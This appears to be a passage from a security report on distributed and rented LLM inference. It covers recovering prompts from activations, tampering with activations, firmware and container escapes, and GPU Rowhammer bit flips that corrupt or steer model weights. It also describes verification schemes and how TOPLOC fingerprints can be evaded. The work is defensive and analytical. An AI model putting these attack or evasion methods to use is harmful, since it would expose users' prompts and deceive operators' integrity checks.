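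Each volunteer's machine holds a block of consecutive layers. The client keeps the table that turns tokens into vectors, and sends the vectors for the prompt to the machine with the first block. Each new token of the answer requires one pass through the whole chain of machines. In a test with 14 machines in Europe and North America, a pass took a little over a second.

During a session, each machine stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it processes only the new token at each step. If a machine fails, the client sends all the earlier inputs for the failed machine's block to a replacement. A compromised replacement that joins near the end of a long conversation therefore receives activations for the whole conversation.

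### How an attacker recovers the prompt

Whoever controls the machine with the first block can easily recover the prompt. An open model's table of vectors is public, so anyone can look up which token each vector stands for. Borzunov and colleagues acknowledged this in 2022. Deeper in the model, the layers have mixed information from many tokens, so the vectors no longer match any table. Later machines might therefore seem to expose much less.

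Activations can reveal almost as much as the prompt itself. In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts nearly perfectly from the activations of several open models. Their attack works because the vector for each token in these models depends only on that token and the ones before it.

An attacker with the model's weights can run every token in the vocabulary through the same layers and see which one produces the first vector that the machine received. Once the attacker knows the first token, they try every possible second token after it, and so on to the end of the prompt. If $a_n$ is the vector received for token $n$, the attacker's guess is

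$$\hat{x}_n = \arg\min_{v}\ \lVert a_n - F(\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_{n-1}, v) \rVert_1$$

Here $v$ is a candidate token, and $F$ runs the text through the layers and gives the vector for its last token. The double bars add up the differences between corresponding numbers in the two vectors. The attacker looks for a close match because GPU rounding varies slightly between runs.

Gemma 2, one of the models the team tested, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so an attacker guessing a 50-token prompt all at once would face $256{,}000^{50}$ possibilities. Guessing one token at a time takes at most 12.8 million attempts. The team used a language model to predict the likeliest tokens and tried those first, which cut the attack to about 100 attempts per token and about two minutes per prompt.

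The same team gave detailed results in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025). They tried to recover 1,000 prompts, each a passage of web text cut to 50 tokens, from activations at six depths between layers 1 and 26 of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. With Gemma, they recovered every prompt exactly at every depth. With Llama, they recovered every prompt up to layer 16 and 99.7% at layer 26. Smaller tests with prompts of more than 200 tokens gave similar results.

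A machine in the chain can recover most of the answer in the same way, because the client feeds each chosen token back through the chain to get the next one.

Volunteer networks usually run open models, so an attacker can download the weights. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) covers attackers who know only the parts of the model on their own machines. Such an attacker can also join the network as a client, send their own prompts, record the activations that reach their machine, and train a small program to match activations to tokens.

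This works because each vector reflects its own token much more than the tokens before it. Luo and colleagues compared the sentences "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" and "Look at the cat sitting on the floor". After the first layer, the activations differed far more at the changed word than at the words after it.

When the attackers could use unlimited prompts of their own, they recovered more than 90% of the text. With few prompts and no sample text to learn from, they typically recovered more than 50%. Early layers leaked more than later ones. A machine's position in the chain therefore matters to an attacker without the weights, but hardly at all to one who has them.

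Malware that infects a machine partway through a session may also be able to recover earlier text. According to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), earlier research showed that a prompt can be recovered from the stored attention results of a single layer. Petals machines keep such results until the session ends.

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, studied the harder task of recovering the prompt from the finished answer. They assumed the attacker runs the last machine in the chain, sees one answer and has the model's weights. They trained a program to convert answers into vectors from which the original model could reconstruct the prompt.

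On eight sets of instructions for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the recovered prompts scored 65.9 out of 100 for shared tokens, and 10.4% matched the original exactly. Without retraining, the same program recovered only 0.9% of prompts exactly from Qwen2-7B. Some answers don't contain enough information to identify the question. For example, "3-1" and "1+1" both produce 2.

Making the model's answers more random gave little protection. Adding noise inside the model's first layer worked better, but the setting with the best balance still lowered answer quality by about 8%. In Petals, the last machine receives activations and the client produces the text, so an attacker there would do better with Thomas and colleagues' method. Ye and colleagues' method is more useful to someone who has obtained only saved answers.

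### Hiding the prompt from the machines

Some designs for private inference shuffle the activations before a machine sees them, changing the order of the tokens, the order of the numbers within each vector, or both. Thomas and colleagues recovered prompts from shuffled activations without trying every possible order, which the designers had argued nobody could do. They sorted the numbers in each received vector and in each guess before comparing them, which removed the effect of shuffling within vectors. To deal with the shuffled tokens, they checked each guess against every vector they had not yet matched. With both kinds of shuffling, they recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of prompts exactly.

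They also tested noise and quantisation on Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the similarity between the recovered text and the original, from 0 to 1, at the layer where the attack worked best. It also gives the model's score on a general test as a share of its normal score.

| Defence | Similarity of recovered text | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 100% |
| Both kinds of shuffling | 1.00 | 100% |
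| Small noise | 0.93 | 101.4% |
| Large noise | 0.91 | 5.8% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.89 | 97.6% |
| Both kinds of shuffling, 8-bit weights | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| Both kinds of shuffling, small noise | 0.07 | 101.4% |

The large noise ruined the model without hiding the prompt. Storing weights in 8 bits, as Petals does to save memory, also left most of the prompt readable. Only shuffling combined with noise nearly stopped the attack without measurably harming the model, since scores slightly above 100% are within the test's normal variation. Thomas and colleagues warn that an improved attack might still defeat this combination. To use it, volunteers would also have to run software that can calculate with shuffled activations.

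Cryptography can give much stronger guarantees. In secure multi-party computation, several machines calculate a result together without any of them seeing the data. But this method is too slow for conversation. *Cascade*, by Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, reports that one leading system takes about five minutes to run a 128-token prompt through Llama-2-7B once.

Cascade, the team's own faster defence, gives each machine the vectors for only some of the tokens. If a machine has the vectors for tokens 2 and 7 but none in between, an attacker has to guess all five tokens from 3 to 7 before checking the result. With Gemma's vocabulary, that means about $10^{27}$ attempts, which would take tens of billions of years at a billion attempts per second. Where the model needs to combine information from different tokens, additional machines do this, and each of them also receives only part of the prompt.

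The team also trained a model to reconstruct the missing text. When the prompt was divided into eight or more shares, the reconstructions scored about 0.2 for similarity. Cascade with eight shares used 18 machines and took 0.74 seconds to run a 128-token prompt through BERT-Base, a small language model. Ordinary inference took 0.09 seconds, and the two cryptographic systems took 34 and 55 seconds.

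Thomas and colleagues do not claim that Cascade is provably secure. Its security also depends on the machines not sharing what they receive. An attacker who controls several of them can combine their vectors and may close the gaps that make guessing impractical.

### How one machine disturbs the others

A machine that only reads activations leaves the answer unchanged, but malware can also alter them. Using the notation from the beginning of the report, suppose that machine $i$ adds an error $\delta$ to its output. The machines after it then calculate

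$$h'_i = h_i + \delta, \qquad h'_{i+1} = f_{i+1}(h'_i), \qquad \dots, \qquad p' = D(h'_K)$$

When one machine sends false activations, each later machine applies the correct layers to the wrong numbers. Layers also combine each token's vector with those of earlier tokens, so a false vector for one token can affect every token after it. Even if the client replaces the machine that sent the false activations, the later machines still store results they calculated from them, so the client should start a new session.

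An attacker may be able to choose the effect as well. Küchler and colleagues' steering backdoor added numbers to the activations inside a single node. A machine in a chain also handles activations, so malware there could probably steer answers without changing the model file, although Küchler and colleagues did not test this.

Borzunov and colleagues point out that false activations might also come from a faulty machine, or from an owner who invents numbers to earn rewards without doing the work. The client cannot easily tell these causes apart from each other or from an attack.

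The machine responsible is also hard to find, because every later machine's output is wrong too. *SENTINEL* (2026) proposes a check for training, in which machines pass numbers along a similar chain. The check tracks running averages of these numbers and looks for unusual changes. In tests it scored above 90% on a measure that counts both missed attacks and false alarms. But training repeats the same process many times, which creates a long record for comparison, and a short conversation provides no such record. For inference, *The Blind Spots of Detection* reported in November 2026 that existing checks between machines fail to identify the malicious one.

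### An answer that uses eight machines

If each machine in a network independently has a 2% chance of being infected with malware, and an answer uses eight machines, the chance that all eight are clean is $0.98^8$, or 85.1%. The remaining 14.9% of answers use at least one infected machine.

Longer chains are riskier. The figure would be 58.9% with the 44 machines that BLOOM might need at 16 bits per weight, and 35.9% with 22 machines. Borzunov and colleagues compressed the weights to save memory and time, but compression also reduces the number of strangers the client has to trust.

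The client could instead send the request through three separate chains and accept whatever at least two of them agree on. In Petals, the client calculates the probabilities itself, so it could hold this vote on every token. If $q = 0.149$ is the chance that one chain contains a compromised machine, the chance that at least two chains do is

$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3 \approx 0.060$$

The risk to the answer falls from 14.9% to about 6.0%. Even then, the compromised chains would have to return the same false result to win the vote.

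But the request now passes through 24 machines, and an attacker could recover the prompt from the activations that each one receives. The chance that at least one is compromised is $1 - 0.98^{24}$, or 38.4%. The client has cut the risk of a false answer by more than half and made a leak more than twice as likely. That may be a good tradeoff for a question about a public fact, where only the answer matters, but it would be a bad one for a prompt containing somebody's medical history.

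Cascade hides the prompt by giving each of its 18 machines less of the text, but any of them can return false numbers. If 2% of machines are compromised, there is a 30.5% chance that at least one of the 18 is compromised.

These figures all assume that infections are independent, but malware often infects many machines together. ShadowRay 2.0 copied itself to the other machines in a cluster, and the malicious LiteLLM packages could reach anyone who automatically installed the newest version. A bad update to the software that volunteers use could infect a large share of the network within hours. The table shows how the risks change as more machines are compromised.

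| Share of machines compromised | One chain of eight is affected | At least two of three chains are affected | A compromised machine sees the data, with three chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.9% | 6.0% | 38.4% |
| 8.3% | 50% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 99.5% |

Above about 8.3%, the majority is more likely to be affected than a single chain, so the extra chains make both risks worse.

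Redundancy can also fail when the average rate of compromise is low. If a bad update infects every machine on one day in 50 and all of them are clean otherwise, each machine is compromised only 2% of the time. But on that day all three chains are affected, and if the malware alters them in the same way, the client sees no disagreement, so three chains are no safer than one. Extra chains help only if they differ in whatever the attacker exploits, such as their software, its version, or their owner.

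Even if machines are infected independently, 2% of them may handle more than 2% of the requests. An attacker who provides fast machines will attract more work if clients choose by speed, as they do in Petals.

### How networks choose, pay and exclude machines

In Borzunov and colleagues' design, each machine measures its own speed and lists it in a shared directory with the layers it holds. A new machine takes the layers where the network is slowest, and machines switch layers later if this would improve the overall speed. The client measures the delay to nearby machines and looks for the fastest chain of machines that together hold the whole model. None of these steps checks whether a machine is honest.

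The client replaces a machine that fails, but this does not remove a machine that keeps responding with false numbers. Release notes for Petals, reproduced by Safety CLI, include an option to block servers. To use it against an attacker, a client would first have to work out which machine was responsible. In an open network, the machine's owner could probably return with a new identity.

Petals didn't pay volunteers when Borzunov and colleagues described it, but they suggested that people who run machines could earn points to spend on faster service or other rewards. Kalavai, a platform for sharing computing power, has added a similar system to a public pool that runs Petals. According to Kalavai's *Public Petals Swarm*, people who contribute machines collect credits, though they could not yet spend them in other pools. Contributors can join and leave whenever they like. Kalavai says its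 pool has the same level of privacy and security as the public Petals network.

Rewards make cheating more attractive, so Borzunov and colleagues also proposed a penalty. An owner could deposit points and publish a hash of each input and output. Anyone with the input could repeat the calculation, and if a trusted third party confirmed an error, the person who found it would receive the deposit. Clients could check their own requests, and "bounty hunters" could send test requests to look for cheats.

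This proposal has two difficulties. Different GPUs can produce slightly different numbers from the same input, so a checker who repeats the calculation correctly might get a different hash. The checker would need the numbers themselves and a rule for how much they can differ. Also, the activations from a real request are enough to recover the prompt, so a client who asks a third party to check an answer also reveals the question. The client would not need a third party if the machine could prove that it had run the right model.

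Bounty hunters can avoid the privacy problem by sending harmless prompts, but a machine that tampers only with certain requests could pass their tests. Two of the gateways Liu and colleagues examined tampered selectively in this way.

Other networks add technical checks. Chutes is a network that runs AI applications, and its documentation, *Security/Integrity*, describes basic protections for every application and trusted execution environments for the highest level of assurance. Some of the software behind these protections is closed-source, so outsiders cannot inspect it.

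Petals asks people not to use its public network for sensitive data, because the volunteers' computers that run the model's layers could recover or alter both prompts and answers. Joining the network does not let other people run custom code on a volunteer's computer, according to another version of Petals' introduction. That would protect the volunteer from clients' code, but it doesn't protect clients if malware reached the computer some other way.

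For sensitive work, Petals recommends a private network of people and organisations that the client trusts and that are allowed to handle the data. This excludes anonymous volunteers and gives the client someone to hold responsible. But a trusted member may not know that their machine is infected, and the malware would receive the same activations as in the public network.

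## Rented servers: what one customer can leave for the next

A company that rents a server to run a model usually gets hardware that earlier customers have used, and on some services other customers use it at the same time. Any of these customers may have left malicious code behind, and those sharing the server may be able to interfere with the company's model.

### Cloudborne

With a bare-metal service, a customer rents an entire physical server and controls everything from the operating system up. When the customer leaves, the provider reinstalls the operating system and rents the server to somebody else. *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019), by the firmware security company Eclypsium, points out that one server can pass through dozens of customers. Eclypsium tested whether the handover removed everything the previous customer had left.

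The baseboard management controller is a small computer on the server's main board that runs its own firmware. Administrators use it to control the server remotely, for instance to reinstall the operating system, so it can reach the server's files, memory and firmware. It can also send data over the network. Programs on the server can send it commands through an internal connection that requires no password. If the controller doesn't check the signature on a firmware update, a customer can install any firmware on it.

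In 2018 the researchers rented a server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud, choosing a data centre that seemed to have few machines of that type. They recorded its serial numbers, changed one bit in a comment inside the management chip's firmware, and added an administrator account. They then returned the server and placed new orders until they got the same machine back.

IBM had removed the extra account, but the altered firmware was still there. The chip had also kept its root password and logs. A former customer who knew the password could have taken control of the server more easily, and a new customer could have used the logs to learn about the previous one's activity. The test showed that altered firmware could survive the handover. The changed bit did nothing, and the test did not show that anyone had attacked IBM's customers. The researchers named the weakness Cloudborne.

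Eclypsium reported the problem in September 2018, and IBM published its response on February 25, 2019. According to Symmetrical Data Security's *Vulnerability involving IBM Cloud Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Firmware* (2019), a copy of IBM's notice, IBM decided that between customers it would rewrite the firmware on every management chip, erase the logs and create new passwords. Tech Monitor reported Eclypsium's claim that it still had unauthorised access to a server the next morning, but IBM may not have made these changes on that server yet.

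IBM rated the flaw as low severity and noted that the chip has little memory and processing power. Eclypsium rated it 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium has the better argument, because the danger comes from what the chip can access, and copying a prompt or a password takes very little computing power. ITPro Today's *Bare-Metal Cloud Firmware Security Fail Isn’t Limited to IBM* reported that other providers used the same kind of hardware.

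### Management chips in AI servers

In March 2025 the same researchers reported a more dangerous flaw in MegaRAC, management firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. Anyone who could reach the management chip's remote interface could skip the login and take control of the server. The affected machines included the HPE Cray XD670, a server with eight NVIDIA GPUs that HPE sells for AI work. In June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, without describing the attacks or naming victims. There is no public evidence that attackers used the flaw to reach a model.

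In September 2025 Binarly, another security company, reported two flaws in the management firmware on servers from Supermicro, a major maker of AI servers. Someone who already had administrator access to the management chip could install altered firmware that passed the signature check. Supermicro said it knew of no attacks. *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-18849* describes a 2026 flaw in IBM's Power servers, which are not specifically AI machines. That flaw also affected the update process and required administrator access.

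A bare-metal customer may get administrator access as part of the service, as IBM's customers did. A flaw that requires this access is therefore more serious on a machine that passes from one customer to the next than on a company's own server.

### From a container or virtual machine to the host

Many AI services run several customers' programs on the same server, in containers that share its kernel. A customer who breaks out of a container can reach the other customers on that server and may be able to attack its management chip.

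In 2025, Wiz found a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to GPUs. When a container started, the toolkit ran a helper program on the host with root access. This program accepted settings from the container's image, the package of files that the customer supplies, so a malicious image could make the helper run the customer's code outside the container.

The attack required a vulnerable version of the toolkit (1.17.7 or earlier) and permission to run one's own image on the host. Attackers can easily get that permission on services that rent GPUs by the container, because those services run customers' images. The attack didn't require a flaw in the GPU itself. NVIDIA fixed the problem in version 1.17.8, but customers couldn't install it themselves because the toolkit runs on the provider's side.

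A virtual machine gives stronger separation than a container, since it has its own kernel. PwnEscape, a flaw disclosed in October 2026, shows that code can sometimes escape a virtual machine too. Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found it during a contest in which the cloud company Vercel invited researchers to break its sandboxes, the small virtual machines that run its customers' code. The flaw is in how the host's Linux kernel handles network packets from a virtual machine. Different parts of the kernel could interpret the same packet differently, so the host copied some of its own memory into outgoing packets.

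The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that on Vercel's live service, Yibelo showed that each packet could leak about 32 bytes of the host's memory, and that an attacker could keep sending packets. He crashed a host and ran code on it only in a laboratory, on his own machines. Vercel said that nobody in the contest had read a customer's files, secrets or application data.

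He later used the flaw to gain root access to a host from inside a virtual machine. According to iTnews, he ran Firecracker, the program that manages these virtual machines, as root and without the protective layer that production systems should use. With that layer, an attacker who took over Firecracker would have had much less power over the host.

PwnEscape works only for someone who can already run code in a virtual machine on a vulnerable host. Amazon said its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were not affected, and neither report describes a real attack. Operators who run their own hosts must install a corrected kernel and restart, since customers can't fix the flaw from inside their virtual machines. Yibelo's team used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reasoning in finding the flaw and paid less than $700 to use the model.

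The effects of an escape can also remain after the customer responsible has left. With root access to the host, an attacker could hide a rootkit in the boot image, as SANSAR's operators did, or install new firmware on a management chip that doesn't check signatures properly.

### What a flipped bit does to a weight

Customers who share a GPU may be able to damage each other's models without breaking out of their own environments. GPU memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Reading some rows very rapidly can make neighbouring rows lose charge, changing a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, an effect known as Rowhammer. The attacker's program reads only its own memory, but the changed bit may belong to another customer.

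Models often store each weight in 16 bits. In one common format, one bit gives the sign $s$, five give the exponent $e$, and ten give the fraction $m$. Except for a few special values, the weight is

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{1024}\right)$$

If a weight is 0.125, flipping the lowest bit of its fraction changes it to about 0.1251, which makes no practical difference. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent $e$ adds 16 to $e$, which multiplies the weight by 65,536 and turns it into 8,192. Each later layer then works with numbers that are far too large.

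Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated this on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that some cloud companies also rent out. They tested four of its memory banks, the sections that contain the rows, and found eight bits they could flip. Each flip took at least 12,300 readings of a row before the memory refreshed its charges, which it does many times a second.

The researchers attacked five image-recognition models. They made each model load into memory that included a bit they could flip, and tried 50 positions, which took about half an hour per model. Two of the four flips they tested hit the highest exponent bit. At the most damaging position, these reduced average accuracy from 71.3% to less than 0.1%, about what random guessing would achieve with the test's 1,000 categories. The other two flips hit fraction bits and had almost no effect.

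The attack required the attacker and the victim to take turns on the same GPU, with their data in the same memory bank. The victim's software also had to reuse freed memory immediately, so that the attacker could influence where the model was stored, and the GPU's error correction had to be off. The researchers found no bit flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080. The attack would also fail if the provider used NVIDIA's option to divide a GPU's memory into separate sections for different customers.

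The Hacker News (2026) reported three further attacks of this kind in April. *GPUBreach* (2026) shows that flipping bits in the GPU's page tables, which record the memory each program may use, lets an ordinary program read and write all of the GPU's memory. The program also gained root access to the host through flaws in NVIDIA's driver. Heise online's *GPUBreach* reports the researchers' claim that they could reduce a language model's accuracy from 80% to zero.

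### How GPUThor defeated error correction

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits alongside the data. On these GPUs, it repairs one flipped bit in each 16-byte group and detects two. In tests by Lin and colleagues, it used about 6.5% of the memory and slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%. That overhead was reasonable while attackers could produce only a few isolated flips.

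*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced far more bit flips than GPUHammer. GPU memory defends against Rowhammer by tracking heavily used rows and refreshing their neighbours. Earlier attacks got around this defence by reading many decoy rows, but they spent most of their time on the decoys. GPUThor concentrates on the rows next to the target and uses decoys mainly when the defence is likely to be tracking reads. With error correction off, the researchers found between about 73,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte on four GPU models, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. GPUHammer had produced 16 per gigabyte on the A6000.

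With that many flips, some fall close together. The team turned on error correction on its own A6000, tested four banks, and caused 94 double errors, which the GPU detected but couldn't repair, and one triple error. The GPU treated the triple error as a single error, wrongly changed a fourth bit, and continued with the wrong data.

Both kinds of error let the researchers take control of the host. They flipped bits in page tables, as in GPUBreach, to reach memory their program wasn't allowed to use. After a double error the GPU stops every program, but only after about 10 milliseconds, and the attack needed less than one. The double-error attack works only if the host's IOMMU, which limits the parts of its memory a device can reach, is off, as it is by default on many Ubuntu systems. The triple-error attack worked even with the IOMMU on.

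The researchers ran an ordinary program, without administrator rights, on a machine that nobody else was using. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes. They didn't show one customer attacking another with error correction on. The attack would add little on a bare-metal server, where the customer already has root access. It matters more if a provider runs customers' programs in containers and relies on those containers to protect the host.

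The researchers showed that the takeover worked with error correction enabled only on the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says it did so on all four GPU models. They rented the other three from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn error correction on. With it off, their exploit took about a minute on each of the four models.

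GPUThor caused no bit flips on the newer GPUs the team tested, or on those with high-bandwidth memory, the type used in the data-centre GPUs that commonly run large models. The team doesn't rule out future attacks on them. NVIDIA published a security notice on August 21, 2026, and the researchers planned to release their code on November 15.

Even a failed attempt can disrupt a shared machine. On the A6000, hammering caused about one unrepairable error an hour, and each one stopped every program on the GPU until a reset. The researchers estimate that, at typical cloud repair times, this would interrupt service for about 5.5 hours a day.

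### From damage to a chosen answer

*SBFA* (2025) showed that one flipped bit can ruin a large language model. But a model that answers nonsense will soon attract complaints, so an attacker who wants to mislead clients needs more precise changes. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) used selected bit flips on a shared A6000 GPU, with error correction off, to change a model's behaviour without ruining its other answers.

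In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) made models give specific false answers to two simple questions, about the first American president and the world's highest mountain. Their program searched a model's final layer for bits that, if flipped, would make the false answers more likely while doing little harm to other answers. Three or four flips were enough to make Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison and Mount Chimborazo, while Llama-3.1-8B took 13 or 14.

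The false answers were easiest to produce if they were already plausible to the model. When they were two names unrelated to the questions, the attack on Qwen took 32 flips and made the model worse at other tasks. Even plausible false answers probably reduced general accuracy. After the attack, Llama answered only 36% or 37% of a set of trivia questions correctly, compared with 61% to 67% after *PrisonBreak*'s flips. An operator who regularly tested the model might notice such a drop.

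Guo and colleagues flipped the bits in the main memory of an old desktop computer, where they had found almost 5.5 million they could flip. Models on GPU servers normally keep their weights in GPU memory. In principle, an attacker could flip bits there to make a model give a chosen answer, but none of these studies did so. GPUThor makes this easier by providing many more bits to choose from. GPUBreach may matter more, because an attacker who can write to all of the GPU's memory could overwrite any weight directly, without needing a weak bit in the right place.

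A weight changed in this way is semi-persistent, meaning it lasts only until the server reloads the model from the correct file on disk. On a busy server, that may not happen for weeks. Some platforms also move an idle customer's data from GPU memory to main memory and back to make room for others. The move would probably preserve the changed weight, because the platform copies whatever the GPU holds.

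### Cleaning between customers

The right way to clean a server depends on what the last customer could have changed.

| What remains | What it survives | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed weight in GPU memory | Later requests, while the model stays loaded | Reloading the model from a clean file |
| Rootkit or start-up service on the host | Restarts | Reinstalling from a clean image |
| Altered management-chip firmware | Reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disks | Rewriting the chip's firmware |
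| GPU with no spare memory rows left | Resets and restarts | Repairing or replacing the GPU |

GPUThor shows how a customer could return a GPU that is easier for the next customer to attack. When the A6000 detects an unrepairable memory error, it replaces the affected row with a spare, but each bank has only eight spares. The researchers used up all eight in 18 hours. After that, the weak row remained in use, and they could cause the same error again even after a restart. The GPU reports when it has run out of spares, so a provider can check before renting it out again.

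Eclypsium recommends that providers rewrite the management chip's firmware, change its passwords and delete its logs after every customer. Checking only the version number is not enough, since someone who alters the firmware can leave the number unchanged. Providers often use the management chip to update the server's start-up firmware, so they should clean the chip first. Otherwise they could be relying on a compromised chip to install the clean copy.

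Signed firmware can prevent the problem because the chip accepts an update only if it carries a valid signature from the manufacturer. Changing a single bit, as the researchers did at IBM, invalidates the signature. But an attacker may find a way around a signature check at installation, as Binarly did with Supermicro's firmware. A hardware root of trust adds a separate component that checks the firmware each time the chip starts. Eclypsium points to Project Cerberus, an open design for such protection. But Binarly reported that one of the Supermicro flaws defeated this kind of check too. Neither measure is meant to stop a machine's owner from physically attacking the hardware.

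Changed weights are easier to deal with. An operator can remove any bit flips, even undetected ones, by reloading the model on a schedule. To detect flips, the operator can hash the weights in GPU memory just after loading them from a trusted file, and again later. The weights don't change during inference, so any difference means that something has altered them. The first hash should come from memory rather than the file because serving software often rearranges the weights as it loads them.

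This check would catch even a change that affects only one answer, which ordinary test questions would probably miss. It would not catch a flip that appeared and disappeared between two checks. It also depends on the host not being compromised, since an attacker with root access could return the expected hash. In that case the operator has to rebuild the host before trusting any result from it.

Error counts can reveal Rowhammer attacks. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) lists the researchers' advice to monitor these counts, avoid sharing GPUs between customers, and restrict untrusted programs. A sudden rise in corrected errors is a good warning, but Lin and colleagues found that the counter nearly stops after a few thousand. The most dangerous event, a triple error, also looks like one successful correction and adds only one to the count. Giving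 each customer a separate GPU prevents them from damaging each other's weights, but the provider still has to clean the machine before the next customer arrives.

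## Checking answers from an untrusted machine

An operator can hash the weights in GPU memory to see whether someone has changed them, but a client can't reach that memory and has only the machine's answers and any evidence it sends with them. Rerunning the same model on a trusted computer would settle most doubts, but a client who could do that for every question wouldn't need the other machine. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to confirm, with less computation, that a particular model produced a particular answer.

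### Why correct machines disagree

The simplest check, hashing the activations on both machines and comparing the hashes, fails because two GPUs running the same model correctly rarely produce exactly the same numbers.

A GPU rounds its results as it goes, so the order of the steps can change the answer. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps about eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. A GPU that calculates (256 + 1) + 1 gets 256, while one that calculates 256 + (1 + 1) gets 258. If the model then subtracts 256, one GPU has 0 and the other has 2.

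*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) traces most of the errors in bfloat16 to such subtractions. The order of the steps can change with the type of GPU, its software version, the code that combines information from different tokens, and the number of GPUs sharing the work.

Rounding errors affect large numbers less than small ones. The researchers generated answers to 2,000 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, then recalculated the activations in a single pass. After about 2,000 tokens, the exponent, which sets a number's rough size, matched exactly for 91.5% of the activations in the last layer. Among the 128 largest activations for each prompt, it matched for 99.5%.

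A checker therefore has to accept small differences, but an attacker can try to hide a change among them.

### Comparing many answers with a reference copy

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared only the text of the answers. Their test needs no cooperation from the operator, who may not know about it.

The client picks about 25 prompts, such as short extracts from Wikipedia, and asks the service to continue each one ten times. The client then collects the same number of continuations from a reference copy of the model. Two answers to the same prompt count as similar if they often have the same token in the same position. The client calculates

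$$D = \bar{s}_{RR} + \bar{s}_{SS} - 2\,\bar{s}_{RS}$$

where $\bar{s}_{RR}$ is the average similarity between two answers from the reference copy, $\bar{s}_{SS}$ is the average between two answers from the service, and $\bar{s}_{RS}$ is the average between one of each. If the service runs the right model, the three averages are nearly equal and $D$ is close to zero.

To set the threshold, the client draws both sets of answers from the reference copy, calculates $D$, and repeats this 1,000 times. The service fails if its score is higher than 95% of these results. A correct service will therefore fail about one test in 20.

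With ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77.4% of the time. (A watermark is a hidden pattern in the choice of words that lets a provider recognise its own text.) The test was much weaker at telling a 16-bit copy from a 32-bit one. It always detected a completely different model, but for two models from the Llama family it did so only about 75% of the time.

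In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 Llama services from nine companies with Meta's original models, and 11 did not match. Each test cost less than a dollar. One company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo did. The test could not show whether a failing service had compressed the model, changed its settings or made a mistake. Co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all its services passed. The paper discloses this connection, and according to the paper, none of the companies saw the results before publication.

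Zhang and colleagues used the same test in their study of resellers, with the official services as the reference. In the test, the answers one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official ones. This supported the fingerprinting results but didn't identify the models the reseller had used. They warn that a service that passes may still not be running the right model, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

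This limitation matters most for backdoors, because a test of 250 continuations would probably not contain the trigger.

### Fingerprints that a checker can recalculate

Ong and colleagues designed TOPLOC to check individual answers. It relies on the fact that checking an answer takes much less time than writing it.

A GPU generating an answer has to run the whole model once for every new token, and it spends much of that time reading weights from memory. A checker already has the finished answer, so it can run the prompt and all the tokens through the model in one pass. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a project that used TOPLOC, reports that checking is up to 100 times faster than generating the answer.

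For every 32 new tokens, the machine takes the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer and finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value. It sends only the polynomial's coefficients and one number needed to read them. This fingerprint takes 258 bytes, compared with 768 bytes for the 128 activations and their positions, or 262 kilobytes for all the last layer's activations over 32 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. Recording the fingerprint adds about a quarter of a millisecond per token on a model with 13 billion weights.

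The checker runs its single pass and finds its own 128 largest activations. It evaluates the polynomial at their positions and compares the results with its own values. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents disagree, or if the fraction parts of the numbers whose exponents agree differ too much on average.

The researchers compared correct machines, altered prompts and different models in bfloat16. The table gives the most mismatches they found for a correct machine and the fewest for an incorrect one.

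| What the machine did | Exponents that disagreed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Ran the right model on a different type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
| Ran the right model with different attention code | At most 28 |
| Added a short hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Added a hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Ran a different model | At least 125 |

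Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed cases, but they chose the thresholds after looking at some of the same measurements, so this may not hold on new hardware. The gap between bfloat16 and 8-bit arithmetic, which an operator might use to save money, was also small. They think a checker could reliably tell the two apart only if it used the same hardware and attention code as the machine it was checking.

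A more serious weakness is that the fingerprint does not show how the machine chose the tokens. Ong and colleagues describe an operator who writes the answer with a small model, then runs the text once through the large model to produce a valid fingerprint. Malware could do the same with an answer written by an attacker. It could also add a hidden instruction to the prompt while the model writes the answer, then leave it out of the pass that makes the fingerprint. The altered prompts in the table were detectable only because the machine did not try to hide them this way.

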